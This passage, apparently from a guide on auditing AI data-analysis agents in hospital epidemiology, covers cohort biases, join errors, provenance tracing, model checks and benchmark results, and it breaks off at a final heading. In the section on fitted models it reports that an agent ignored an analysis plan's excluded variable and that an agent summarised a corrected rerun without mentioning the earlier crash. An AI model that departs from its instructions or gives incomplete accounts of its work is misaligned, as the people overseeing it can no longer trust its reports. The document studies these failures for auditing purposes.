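The flow table should also split the counts by treatment group where possible. If the hospital agent starts its comparison at day 30, a further row would show 80 patients removed, all of them untreated. That would prompt the auditor to ask why the rule affected only one group. But the table can't show patients the code list missed, because they were never counted in its first row. To find them, the auditor has to search outside the cohort, for example among patients who take heart failure drugs but have no matching diagnosis.

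### Missing records and the denominator

If a patient is readmitted to a different hospital, this hospital's database has no record of it, and the agent counts the patient as having stayed well. Suppose 20 of the 50 treated patients who returned after day 30 went elsewhere. The recorded readmission rates would be 30/300 (10%) for treated patients and 70/420 (16.7%) for the others, and drug A would again appear to work.

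Ziletti and colleagues saw related mistakes in real projects, where statistics from sparsely filled columns described only part of a cohort, without any warning. The auditor should ask for the number of missing values in each treatment group for every column the analysis uses. Most regression software also drops rows with missing values, so the auditor should check that the number of patients in the fitted model matches the last row of the flow table. If it doesn't, the agent has made an exclusion it didn't list.

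The auditor checks whether everyone in the denominator could have had the event. Someone who took drug A before the hospital stay can't start it afterwards, but a query that covers only the 30 days after discharge would count a repeat prescription as a new start. The auditor should check that the query also searches earlier prescriptions.

### How well agents make these choices

Ziletti and colleagues built a set of questions called EpiTrap to test whether agents avoid known mistakes in epidemiology. There are 156 questions for a US database in its native format, meaning its own layout of tables, and 153 for OMOP, a common format that many institutions use. Each question hides one trap. For example:

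- A question about severe high blood sugar gives a threshold in one unit, but the database mixes units.
- A question about new cases of gout requires the agent to exclude people who already had it.
- A question about cervical cancer screening requires it to exclude women who have no cervix, for instance after surgery.

Other traps involve missing data, time windows and *protopathic bias*, in which a drug seems to cause a disease because doctors prescribed it for its early symptoms. An agent passes if its method avoids the trap, whatever steps it takes.

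The researchers compared a fixed sequence of steps, which writes a query and runs it without revision, with agents that could inspect the data and revise their work. The ranges cover different agent frameworks and prompts:

| System | Native format | OMOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 50% | 49% |
| Agents with Claude Sonnet 5 | 75–83% | 62–84% |
| Agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72–75% | 57–75% |
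| Agents with gpt-oss-120b | 38–54% | 47–61% |

Agents with the two stronger models clearly beat the fixed sequence, probably because they could look at the data before choosing a definition. Telling an agent to criticize its own interpretation and design raised Sonnet 5's score on the native questions from 75% to 83% in one framework, but made no consistent difference elsewhere. The paper doesn't give scores by type of error, so it is unclear whether agents handle time windows better than denominators.

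Even the best configurations fell into about one trap in six. Ordinary questions may contain fewer traps, but an agent that avoids the tested trap can still make another mistake, so the scores are an upper limit on the share of fully correct answers.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, graded the responses. They agreed on 82% of the native questions (Cohen's kappa 0.62) and 87% of the OMOP questions (kappa 0.75), and Claude Opus 4.8 settled the disagreements. The agreement is reasonable, but no human graded the responses, and two of the three graders come from Anthropic, which also makes the top-scoring model.

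Questions about groups are much harder for agents than questions about one patient. In *EHR-Complex*, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort averaged about 85% across six topics on single-patient questions and 45% on questions about groups. Newer models may do better. The gap exists because a small mistake in a rule applies to every patient in a cohort question, rather than changing one patient's answer at most. Some failures may also come from faulty questions, though experts judged 95% of a sample of 500 especially hard ones to be valid.

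Instructions about local data can make agents much better at building cohorts. Li and colleagues tested agents on cohort-building tasks in three complex synthetic databases. With only descriptions of the tables, the agents completed none of the 144 runs correctly. When they could search a library of local procedures, they completed 87 correctly. When the researchers' own system, VirtualTrialHarness, selected the relevant procedures for each stage, they completed 137 correctly. Hospitals rarely have such a well-organized library, and analysts have never written down much of this knowledge.

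### Revising a cohort without losing earlier decisions

If the auditor finds the immortal time bias, the hospital will ask the agent to fix the start date. The agent might fix the date but drop the rule that excludes deaths in hospital. Something similar happened when Li and colleagues clarified one requirement and asked for a revision. In the runs with VirtualTrialHarness, 19 incorrect cohorts became correct, but 11 correct ones became incorrect.

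*CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that changes only the part of a cohort definition that the user corrects. The agent stores each requirement separately, along with the logic that connects them. When a requirement changes, the agent recalculates it and anything that depends on it, and keeps the other results. For example, if the user raises a potassium threshold from 5.5 to 6.0, the agent rechecks the blood tests but not the diagnoses.

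They tested local editing on 100 scenarios with 126 corrections and compared it with rewriting the whole definition each time. On a score that combines missed and wrongly added requirements, local editing got 77.0% and rewriting got 76.4%, a difference well within chance. For corrections made after the definition was complete, local editing took 17 seconds and rewriting took 49. The evidence supports local editing for speed, but doesn't show that it protects earlier decisions better.

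Local editing may even be worse at combining rules. It got the logic right in 85.7% of 35 cases, compared with 94.3% for rewriting, although a gap that size could be chance in so small a sample. Suppose a user asks for patients with diabetes or hypertension, then adds that they must be under 40. The right definition is

(diabetes or hypertension) and under 40.

If the agent attaches the age limit only to hypertension, every older patient with diabetes stays in the cohort, even though all three requirements are present. Local editing also produced a clarifying question in only one of eight deliberately ambiguous cases, compared with four for rewriting. Both versions used a small, compressed model, so a stronger model might do better on all these measures.

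Whichever method the agent uses, the auditor should compare the old and new definitions rule by rule and put their flow tables side by side. Correcting the start date should not change the counts for secondary diagnoses and hospital deaths.

### Why automatic checks miss wrong cohorts

RADAR's checks greatly reduced transformation errors but barely reduced errors of scope or selection, probably because a wrong cohort can be internally consistent, unlike many faulty joins. In the biased comparison, the 300 treated and 500 untreated patients add up to 800, every patient appears once, and all the dates are valid. The mistake is in how the tables relate to the question, which *Fail Loudly* says RADAR leaves the language model to interpret.

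Li and colleagues' tests included both obvious and hidden failures. They adapted another system, HealthFlow, to work with a catalog of 1,024 tables, though its own developers might have adapted it better. HealthFlow's programs ran successfully in 41 of 48 attempts, but only one produced a fully correct set of results. Another 23 returned an empty cohort, which a simple check would catch, and the other 17 produced readable tables with at least one wrong result.

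A program can catch more of these errors if someone first writes the protocol as rules. For example, a rule against any overlap between the window for assigning treatment and the window for counting outcomes would have stopped the agent at step 16. A person still has to judge whether 30 days was a sensible limit for starting the drug, and check whether the hospital wanted to count only returns for heart failure.

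Ziletti and colleagues found that the mistakes that mattered in real projects raised no errors and produced plausible numbers. They came to rely on experts to judge whether results made sense, and treated unexpected zeros and near-perfect matches as warnings. A cardiologist would probably question a drug that seemed to cut readmissions from 30.0% to 16.7%, but might well accept a result biased by two or three points, which is about the size of many real drug effects.

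## Checking the table joins

An agent can select the right patients and still get a wrong estimate when it adds information from other tables, because a join can repeat some patients and drop others. Among the 720 patients followed from day 30, the correct readmission rates are 50/300 with drug A and 70/420 without it, both 16.7%.

### What a join does to the rows

Most joins are *equi-joins*, which pair two rows when their keys are equal. A key can consist of one column or several (*Uber-Join*, 2026). If two hospitals each number their patients from 1, for example, the key has to combine the hospital's name with the patient number.

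If a key value occurs *a* times in one table and *b* times in the other, the join produces *a* × *b* rows for that value.

- In a *one-to-one* join, each value occurs at most once in both tables, so nothing repeats. The hospital's patients would join this way to a table with one date of birth per patient.
- In a *one-to-many* join, the values are unique in only one table. Joining patients to prescriptions repeats a patient's details beside each of their prescriptions.
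- In a *many-to-many* join, values repeat in both tables. A patient with 3 prescriptions and 4 blood tests gets 3 × 4 = 12 rows, most of which put a prescription beside an unrelated test.

An *inner join* keeps only the rows that have a match in the other table. A *left join* keeps every row of the first table and leaves the other table's columns blank where nothing matches. Once the cohort is final, a left join is usually safer because it can't remove patients, though it can still repeat them.

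### What to check at each join

| Check | What the auditor computes | Correct result for the 720 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | What one row stands for, before and after | A patient both times |
| Key uniqueness | Rows and distinct keys in each table | No patient number occurs twice in either table |
| Unmatched rows | Keys without a match, counted from each side | Every patient without a match is still in the result |
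| Row count | Rows and distinct patients after the join | 720 of each |
| Totals | The sum of a column that the join shouldn't change | 120 readmissions |
| Time order | Dates in the joined rows | Treatment and test results up to day 30, readmissions after it |

The auditor should measure uniqueness in the data, because a database's own description can be misleading. For example, a table of prescriptions might use the patient number and the date together as its key. The description would then mark the patient number as part of a key, although the same number can occur in many rows. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) presents a business analytics system that, before accepting a join, checks that the two columns share values and have compatible types, and that the values in one of the columns are unique.

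Unmatched rows can be harmless. The 420 untreated patients should have no prescription for drug A, and many prescriptions belong to people outside the cohort. But if hardly any prescriptions match, the same patient number may be stored differently in the two tables, such as "417" in one and "00417" in the other.

A join on patient number ignores dates, so it can bring in information from the wrong time. If the agent gives each patient their most recent kidney test, the test for patients who were readmitted may come from the second stay. A variable meant to describe their health before readmission would then be measured after it. Tables that keep old versions of their records cause a similar problem. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) gives the example of a line removed from an order, which reappears when a query reads every version. In the same way, a cancelled prescription could make an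 untreated patient appear treated.

### A join that repeats patients

Suppose the agent has to find the date when each patient started drug A. It joins the 720 patients to a table with one row per *fill*, meaning one collection of the drug from a pharmacy. Of the 300 treated patients, 200 have one fill and 100 have three. The agent uses a left join, so the untreated patients stay in the table with a blank date.

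| Group | Patients | Rows after the join | Patients readmitted | Rows marked as readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, one fill | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Treated, three fills | 100 | 300 | 10 | 30 |
| Untreated | 420 | 420 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 720 | 920 | 120 | 140 |

The treated rate is now 70/500 (14.0%), compared with 70/420 (16.7%) for untreated patients, so a useless drug appears to prevent readmissions. The estimate is wrong because the join counts patients with three fills three times, and they returned less often (10%) than patients with one fill (20%). Real data could easily show this pattern, since a patient who is back in hospital stops collecting refills. If one-fill and three-fill patients had returned at the same rate, the repeated rows would have left the treated rate at 16.7%, but the 920 rows would still overstate the sample size and make the confidence interval too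 narrow.

The best repair is to reduce the fills to one row per patient, with the earliest date, before joining. *ORQ* (2025), a system for analyzing confidential data, similarly summarizes one table before a join when keys repeat in both, so that each key occurs once in that table. Removing duplicates after the join is less reliable. SQL's DISTINCT removes a row only if it matches another in every selected column, and the three rows for one patient have different fill dates. Checking the time order might also have prevented the error, because with monthly refills a patient's second and third fills would come after day 30, and the agent had no reason to use them.

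Karayannidis calls this kind of repetition a *fan trap* and shows how to detect it before running any code. His method starts from the declared grain of each input table, works out the grain after every operation, and compares the final grain with the one the analyst intended. In the hospital example, the declared grains are a patient and a fill. The join produces one row per patient and fill, which is finer than the intended one row per patient, so the method would report an error. But someone has to declare the grains correctly, because column names don't show what a row is supposed to represent.

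A trial run on a small sample can easily miss a fan trap. If an auditor tested the prescription join on five random patients, there would be a 47% chance that none had three fills, in which case the row count would look right.

A join with no key repeats rows the most, because it pairs every row of one table with every row of the other. *Fail Loudly* describes an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows belonged together and got 25 rows instead of five. When RADAR's agent attempted the same merge, RADAR rejected it, and the agent then paired the entries by rank. RADAR's rule only covers joins without a key, so it wouldn't stop the hospital's join to the fills, which has a valid one.

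### A join that drops patients

The agent might next add kidney function from a laboratory table. Suppose the table has at most one row per patient and no rows for 60 of the untreated patients, 20 of whom were readmitted. An inner join drops all 60. The treated rate stays at 16.7%, but the untreated rate falls to 50/360 (13.9%), so the same ineffective drug now appears harmful.

Agents make this mistake often enough for researchers to list it as a type of error. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a test for agents that build data pipelines, describes inner joins that exclude valid rows as the typical wrong choice of join. *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (2025) also lists using an inner join instead of a left join in its analysis of 70 failed queries. In *Fail Loudly*, an agent lost a year of data this way, although the join ran without an error. RADAR had recorded an inspection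 of the data that showed the missing year, which guided the repair.

Karayannidis's method can identify joins that might lose rows, but it can't determine whether this one does, because the table descriptions are the same whether the laboratory tested every patient or only half of them. The auditor has to count the unmatched patients in the data.

A left join would keep the 60 patients with a blank test result, but a regression that includes kidney function would usually drop them later. The auditor therefore still has to compare the fitted model's patient count with the cohort's, even when every join kept all its rows.

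An agent could make both mistakes in one analysis:

| | Correct joins | Fills repeated | Untested patients dropped | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 720 | 920 | 660 | 860 |
| Distinct patients | 720 | 720 | 660 | 660 |
| Readmissions counted | 120 | 140 | 100 | 120 |
| Treated rate | 16.7% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Untreated rate | 16.7% | 16.7% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Difference (points) | 0 | −2.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 |

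Together, the two mistakes happen to leave the estimate almost exactly right and the total of 120 readmissions correct, so an auditor who checked only the total would approve the table. Errors can also cancel out in the row count, for instance if a join drops 60 patients and repeats 60 others. Auditors can avoid being misled by counting both rows and distinct patients after every join, not just at the end.

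### Tracing a joined row back to its sources

The row count of 920 shows that some rows are repeated, but not which patients they belong to. To find those patients, the auditor needs the *lineage* of each row, meaning the input rows that produced it. Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan set out much of the theory in *Why and Where* (2001), which distinguishes two kinds of provenance. *Why-provenance* gives every set of input rows that is enough on its own to produce an output row. *Where-provenance* identifies the input cell that supplied a value.

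Suppose patient 417 has one row in the cohort, *p*, and three fills, *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃. If a query asks which patients have a fill, patient 417 is in the answer for three separate reasons, and the why-provenance lists them all:

{*p*, *f*₁}, {*p*, *f*₂}, {*p*, *f*₃}.

The joined table has three rows for this patient, each with a readmission value. All three values have the same where-provenance, a single cell in row *p*. Across the whole table, 920 readmission values come from 720 cells, so the auditor can see that the join copied outcomes.

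Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen turned such lists into algebra in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). A *semiring* is a set of values that one can add and multiply by the familiar rules, though not necessarily subtract. Their method gives each input row a symbol. It multiplies the symbols when a join combines rows, and adds them when there are several ways to reach the same result. Patient 417's place in the answer becomes

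*p*·*f*₁ + *p*·*f*₂ + *p*·*f*₃ = *p*·(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃).

The auditor can get different information from this expression by replacing its symbols. Setting them all to 1 gives 3, the number of times the table counts the patient. Then changing *f*₂ and *f*₃ to 0 gives 1, the count if the agent keeps only the earliest fill. Replacing the symbols with true or false, multiplication with "and", and addition with "or" gives whether the patient appears at all.

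The 2007 theory doesn't cover unmatched rows, such as those a left join keeps. *I-Rex* (2026), an interactive tool for finding errors in SQL, handles them by labeling each joined row with the identifiers of its input rows and using a special symbol for "no row". An untreated patient's label would contain the patient's identifier and that symbol, and I-Rex can show why the row has blanks.

With such labels, finding the repeated patients takes one more query, which counts the rows for each patient identifier:

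```
join to the fills
  patients with 1 row:    620   (200 treated, 420 untreated)
  patients with 3 rows:   100   (all treated)

join to the laboratory table
  patients with 1 row:    660   (300 treated, 360 untreated)
  patients with 0 rows:    60   (all untreated)
```

The last line requires comparing the output with the original list of patients, because a patient missing from the output has no label there.

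Lineage takes little storage for a table of this size, since 920 rows with two identifiers each need only 1,840 labels. A join of five large tables that produces 10 million rows would need 50 million labels, or about 400 megabytes at 8 bytes each. Lineage is harder to record for summaries, because a single rate can depend on thousands of rows and its full algebraic expression has a term for each. Rows are also much harder to trace through an agent's Python code than through SQL, because the code may combine them in ways that no database records. An auditor can avoid most of this storage and work by keeping the original tables and adding identifiers only when rerunning a suspicious join.

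### Keys that match the wrong rows

Lineage shows which rows the join combined, but not whether they belong together. Suppose the laboratory table has separate columns for patient numbers and blood sample numbers, both with six digits. If the agent joins on the sample number, some sample numbers will match patient numbers by chance, and the lineage will correctly record that the join assigned the result of sample 100417 to patient 100417.

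Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found this mistake in two queries that people had written as model answers. The table of patent citations had one column for the citing patent and another for the cited patent, and both queries used the wrong one. The join still returns matches because both columns contain real patent numbers.

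Language models can make the same error when two columns look alike. *EcoTable* (2026), a paper on a system for combining tables, reviewed 100 errors manually and found that a model may treat columns as joinable because they have similar names and share example values such as "PN-8832". A test for overlapping values would also pass such a join.

To catch a wrong key, the auditor can compare a column that both tables contain but the join didn't use. For example, if the hospital's laboratory table also records dates of birth, the dates should match those in the patient table in almost every joined row when the key is right, but in almost none when it is wrong. If the tables share no other column, the auditor has to ask someone who knows the database.

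### How often agents get joins wrong

Testini and colleagues found in their 2025 survey that tests of data-science systems largely ignored data management, in which they include integrating data sources. The few exceptions included the Spider tests, in which a system translates questions into database queries.

In an early measurement, *Spider 2.0* (2024) classified the errors in a random sample of 300 examples and attributed 8.3% to joins and 27.6% to the wrong tables or columns. Many of the databases didn't declare *foreign keys*, which state that a column in one table refers to the key of another, so the models had to guess the link from names and descriptions. The best agent at the time solved only 21% of the full set of tasks, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

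Later studies don't measure quite the same thing, and several still used old models:

- *DIVER* (2026) found join errors in 14.4% of 154 questions for its baseline system. Giving the system more evidence about the database reduced this to 9.8%.
- *Reward Blindness* (2026) reports warnings from an automatic error detector for four systems that all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A warning about a poor choice of tables to join occurred at rates of 5.1% to 11.9%, and a warning about a wrong join condition at 0.1% to 0.9%.
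- *DataSpace* (2026) examined 136 failures by a newer model, Grok 4.5. In 17 of them (12.5%), the agent had misunderstood what the output should contain or what one row should represent. Only 3 came from choosing the wrong source.

The very low rate for wrong join conditions is probably due more to the detector missing these errors than to the systems rarely making them, since a wrong key can look normal in the data.

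Questions that need more joins are harder. *SQLMorph* (2026) expanded existing questions so that they required extra joins, and accuracy fell for all three systems tested. To find out why, the researchers retested one system on questions it had failed in their expanded form, restoring the original wording but keeping the background information prepared for the expanded version. The system then answered 54.9% correctly at the one-join level, but only 24.1% at the four-join level. Both the extra joins and the larger amount of background information therefore contributed to the failures.

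All such measurements depend on the reference answers being correct, but these contain join errors too. Jin and colleagues found mistakes in 263 of 498 questions from BIRD, a widely used set that supplied the questions for *DIVER* and *Reward Blindness*, and in 76 of 121 from a version of Spider 2.0. Four of the Spider reference answers counted repeated rows after a join or a similar operation. When Jin and colleagues corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, the accuracy of one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%. In 12 cases, correcting only the reference query changed the mark on CHESS's answer from wrong to right, and in 5 of these the original reference query had counted some items more than once. Another system lost credit on two questions because it had made the same mistake as the human annotators.

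The Data Agent Benchmark tests more realistic joins. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which is based on interviews with six companies that were building data agents. Each of its 104 questions requires information from at least two databases, and 73% involve keys that don't match as written, such as "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another. The best of three agents, GPT-5.5 in Codex, answered 57% correctly on average. The paper doesn't report join errors separately. A language model attributed 57% of wrong answers to faulty implementation, 31% to a bad plan and 11% to the wrong data, and it fully agreed with a human reviewer on 20 of 30 runs.

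An auditor should count unmatched rows even when an agent reports no difficulty, because the agent may not notice that the join keys are damaged. For one set of questions, about US government contracts, the researchers altered the contract numbers separately in two tables, for example by replacing some zeros with the letter O. When warned that the keys were damaged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 53.5 tool calls per attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 48.9. Without the warning, they averaged 39.4 and 22.7, never discovered the damage, and returned wrong answers.

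## Checking the fitted model

An agent can select the right patients and join the tables correctly but still fit a model that estimates something other than what was asked, or that overstates how certain the estimate is. At this stage, the auditor examines only the model that produced the reported estimate, not models the agent tried and dropped.

### Comparing the text with the code

The auditor should write out the model's formula from the code alone, then from the report, and compare the two term by term. If the hospital's report describes a logistic regression adjusted for age and sex, the formula from the code should contain only readmission, drug A, age and sex. If the agent wrote or received a plan before the run, the auditor should compare the plan's formula as well.

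Agents can depart from an analysis plan even when the plan includes the reasons for its choices, Wu, Fu and colleagues found in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, September 2026). They used public data on 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital for a retinal disease. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three products (Chat, Code and the more autonomous Cowork) on three tasks: proposing research questions, planning and running an analysis, and running an analysis that the researchers had planned. They repeated each combination three times, for 27 runs in total. An earlier paper had analyzed the same data, so they could compare each run with that paper's published script and results.

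| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposing questions | 18 questions, with average ratings of 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty |
| Writing a plan | All 9 plans chose the right statistical framework |
| Selecting the cohort | 2 of 9 runs matched the published cohort with the agent's plan, and 7 of 8 completed runs with the researchers' plan |
| Estimating median times to an event | Nearly identical in all 17 completed runs |
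| Fitting the regression | All 8 completed runs with the researchers' plan included a variable that the plan excluded |
| Writing a summary | 8 of 17 fully satisfactory, 7 with minor problems, 2 with serious errors |

The variable in the regression row was the number of injections into the eye. The agent included it in the formula even though the plan gave the reason for leaving it out. The main result was a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event happens in different patients. It was 1.22 to 1.26 instead of 1.43 in four of the eight runs, and almost exactly right in the other four. An auditor who compared only the estimates would have approved half of the wrong formulas.

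A run's estimate can differ from the published one simply because the units differ. Several runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter on the eye chart, while the published figure was per five letters. The two agree, since 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44.

One run did much worse, splitting the follow-up periods into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This error inflated the model's patient-ranking score from 0.75 to 0.87 and reversed the direction of another result, which the agent called paradoxical in its summary instead of questioning it. In a different run, the script crashed, and the agent described a corrected rerun in its summary without mentioning the crash.

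This was a small study of one model on one dataset that people had already cleaned. Calling the cohort mismatches errors may also be a little harsh, because the agent used a strict inequality where the published analysis used a non-strict one, and its instructions hadn't specified the boundary.

### Does the model estimate the estimand?

The hospital wants the difference between two readmission rates, but a logistic regression gives an odds ratio. The difference that an odds ratio implies depends on the readmission rate without drug A. If that rate is 16.7%, an odds ratio of 0.8 implies a rate of 13.8% with the drug, a reduction of 2.9 points. If it is 50%, the same odds ratio implies a rate of 44.4%, a reduction of 5.6 points. To get the difference the hospital wants, the agent has to use the fitted model to predict every patient's risk with and without drug A, average each set of predictions,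 and subtract one average from the other. The auditor should look for that step in the log.

The choice of software can change the estimand without anyone intending it. Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, tested Claude on past Nesta projects and described the results in *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst*. When asked for the average effects of survey variables, Claude reported effects for individuals whenever it used R and effects for the population when it used Python. Nesta considers both defensible, but attributes the difference to the most popular packages in each language rather than the research question.

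An estimate can also look right when the design behind it is wrong. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions with real datasets and marked its research design separately from its estimate. The model named the right quantity to estimate for 74.7% of the questions and got every part of the design right for only 37.9%. Yet 83.3% of its estimates fell inside the reference answer's 95% confidence interval. In 28 of the 44 cases where it named the wrong quantity, the model had only used the wrong technical name for an effect at a cutoff, which needn't have changed the calculation.

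### Variables measured after treatment

Adjusting for a variable that the treatment can affect may create a difference where none exists. Suppose that among the 720 patients, a third of each treatment group is frail, but the hospital never recorded frailty. With or without drug A, 30% of frail patients and 10% of the others are readmitted. The drug reduces leg swelling, but this doesn't affect readmission.

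At a check-up on day 30, every frail patient has swollen legs. Among the other patients, half of the untreated ones have swelling and none of the treated ones do. If the agent adjusts for swelling, it compares these groups:

| Swelling on day 30 | Started drug A | Did not start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30/100 = 30% | 56/280 = 20% | +10 points |
| No | 20/200 = 10% | 14/140 = 10% | 0 |
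| All patients | 50/300 = 16.7% | 70/420 = 16.7% | 0 |

All the treated patients who still have swelling are frail, compared with half of the untreated patients with swelling. The adjusted comparison, averaged over all 720 patients, makes the drug look harmful by 5.3 points.

The swelling measurement would pass the time check on the join, which only required test results to be from day 30 or earlier. Checking the model requires a stricter rule, because a patient who started the drug on day 3 had already taken it for weeks by day 30. The safest variables are those the hospital measured by the day of discharge.

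In the tests by Sawarni and colleagues, GPT-5.3 included a harmful variable of this kind in 10 answers, but left out a necessary one in 42. In 24 questions based on one textbook dataset, it mistook an observational study for a randomized trial and adjusted for no variables, although the description listed 25 baseline characteristics. The benchmark has only one accepted design per question, so some defensible choices may have lost marks.

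### Missing values

An agent can stop a regression from dropping the 60 untreated patients without a kidney test by filling in the missing results, but the auditor then has to check the values it used. A zero would mean that a patient's kidneys had failed. A third of these 60 patients returned to hospital, compared with 14% of the other untreated patients, so they were probably sicker than average. Filling in the average of the other patients' results seems more reasonable than using zero, but it would hide that difference.

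For each treatment group, the log should therefore record how many values the agent dropped or filled in, and the code that did it. If the agent wrote one constant into many rows, listing the column's most frequent values will usually reveal it. A better method is *multiple imputation*, which draws several plausible values for each gap and includes the uncertainty in the standard error. But the right method depends on why the laboratory never tested those 60 people, which multiple imputation doesn't reveal.

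### Patients grouped in hospitals

Ordinary regression software treats every row as independent. Repeated rows from a faulty join break that assumption, but rows can also be dependent when the table correctly has one row per patient.

Take a new sample of 720 patients from 36 hospitals, with 20 patients in each. Fifteen of the hospitals give drug A to all their patients and the other 21 give it to none. The drug still does nothing, but some hospitals have higher readmission rates than others for unrelated reasons. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between hospitals, here 0.05. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models, gives Kish's formula for the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of average size *n*, it is

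1 + ρ(*n* − 1) = 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of √1.95 = 1.40. If the agent reports a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.4, with a p-value of 0.016, the corrected z is 2.4/√1.95 = 1.72 and the p-value is 0.086. The 720 patients provide about as much information as 720/1.95 = 369 independent ones.

Two log entries would show the omission:

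```
step 21   inspected:  hospital_id and drug_a in all 720 rows
                      36 hospitals, 20 patients in each
                      drug_a has one value per hospital

step 22   operation:  logistic regression
                      readmitted ~ drug_a + age + sex
                      standard errors: default (independent rows)
          rows:       720 in, 720 used
          result:     z = 2.4, p = 0.016
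```

Step 21 shows that treatment varied only between hospitals, and step 22 shows that the agent ignored this. If the agent never inspected the hospital column, the auditor can get the same counts from the input table for step 22.

Correlation within hospitals isn't enough to justify the full correction. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and others showing that the need for it depends on the sampling and on how patients were assigned to treatment. If treatment had been randomized separately for each patient within a hospital, dividing z by 1.40 would be too severe. *GYROval* also cites advice that *clustered standard errors*, the usual software correction, tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups. With 36 hospitals, the auditor should treat a p-value just below 0.05 with suspicion even after the correction.

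The mistake can matter just as much in real data. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes pilot data in which three language models each reviewed the same proposed code changes. Treating the reviews as independent gave a p-value of 0.044. Grouping them by code change raised it to 0.19, and grouping them by software project raised it to 0.25.

Comparing an agent's result with a published one may not reveal this error. Wu and colleagues found that neither the published eye analysis nor the agents had grouped measurements by patient.

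### Warnings and untested assumptions

Statistical software often prints a warning about a bad fit and returns a result anyway. For example, if none of the patients over 90 returned to hospital, a logistic regression with a separate term for that age group has no finite best estimate for it. An agent's script can hide such warnings with `warnings.filterwarnings("ignore")` in Python or `suppressWarnings()` in R. Programmers often add these lines just to keep the output short, so finding one doesn't prove that the agent concealed a problem. The auditor should remove the line, rerun the model and read any warnings that appear.

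Software gives no warning about many other problems, and an agent may notice one without acting on it. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about whether tumours with more mutations also had a higher proportion of cancer cells in the sample. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values but still fitted a linear regression, and those values made the association highly significant. A rank-based test, which extreme values barely affect, found no significant association.

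That task comes from a set of 425 hypothesis tests on real data, some with added traps such as outliers or grouped observations. On the 222 hard ones, GPT-5.4 made the right decision about significance 58.3% of the time, but only 30.5% of its answers also had a p-value close to the reference, meaning that its z-statistic was within 0.5 of the reference value. The hospital's uncorrected z of 2.4 would fail this check because it is 0.68 too high. The 58.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent choosing between only two decisions can reach the right one with the wrong method.

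Agents seem much better at checking assumptions when someone asks them to. In the eye study, only one run mentioned the regression's main assumption, that a variable's relative effect stays constant over time, and none tested it. When Wu and colleagues later asked for diagnostic checks, the agents ran them successfully in 17 of 18 runs. Running a check is easier than interpreting it, however. Nesta's analysts had concluded that the data in a policy evaluation violated the method's core assumptions before Nesta gave Claude the evaluation to reanalyze. No agent run reached that conclusion, even when its model and estimates were nearly identical to the analysts', and most described the evidence as reassuring or inconclusive.

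### Leakage from test data into training

The hospital might also want a model that predicts which patients will return. *Leakage* occurs when information from the test data gets into training, which makes the model look more accurate than it will be on new patients.

Repeated patients are a common cause of leakage between the training and test sets. Suppose the agent predicts from the table of stays and puts a random 80% of the rows in the training set and the rest in the test set. A patient with two stays then has a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) of appearing in both sets. The model can learn that patient's unusual combination of diagnoses from one stay and use it to predict the outcome of the other. The auditor checks for this by counting the patient numbers that occur in both sets. The count should be zero.

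Leakage can also happen before the split, for instance if the agent fills in missing kidney results with an average that includes the test patients. A variable may also reveal the outcome. One example is the number of days each patient spent in hospital during the 90 days after discharge.

Even moderate leakage can noticeably inflate a score. In an experiment reported in *Chasing Shadows* (2025), adding 20% of the test data to the training data raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11 for models that look for security flaws in code. The gain could be quite different for hospital data.

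#### An automatic auditor for machine-learning pipelines

Some agents build the whole prediction model, choosing the data preparation, the type of model and its settings. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 such systems and found that all of them relied on final performance as the main measure of success and none systematically scored the individual decisions.

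Researchers designed an auditor that reads an agent's log after the run and scores each decision. They tested it on 125 decisions, 75 of which contained a planted fault, such as scaling the data before splitting it, using the outcome to build a variable, or shuffling data that should stay in time order. The auditor found 68 of the 75 faults and raised 5 false alarms. It did worse at comparing the agent's stated reasoning with its actions, classifying only 6 of 12 mismatches correctly.

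The auditor also found weaknesses in finished models that had scored well. One model predicted who survived the Titanic with 96.9% accuracy, but its predicted probabilities differed from the actual survival rates by 28.8 percentage points on average. A model of California house prices explained 86% of the variation, but its typical error almost quintupled when 30% of the input values were missing.

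These results are weak evidence of how well a language model would audit real work. Du and colleagues describe a language model as the judge, but say later in the paper that their experiments used hand-written rules with simulated noise. Faults were also unrealistically common, at 60% of decisions. If only 5 decisions in 100 were faulty, the same detection and false alarm rates would produce about 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones.

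### What a rule can check and what needs subject knowledge

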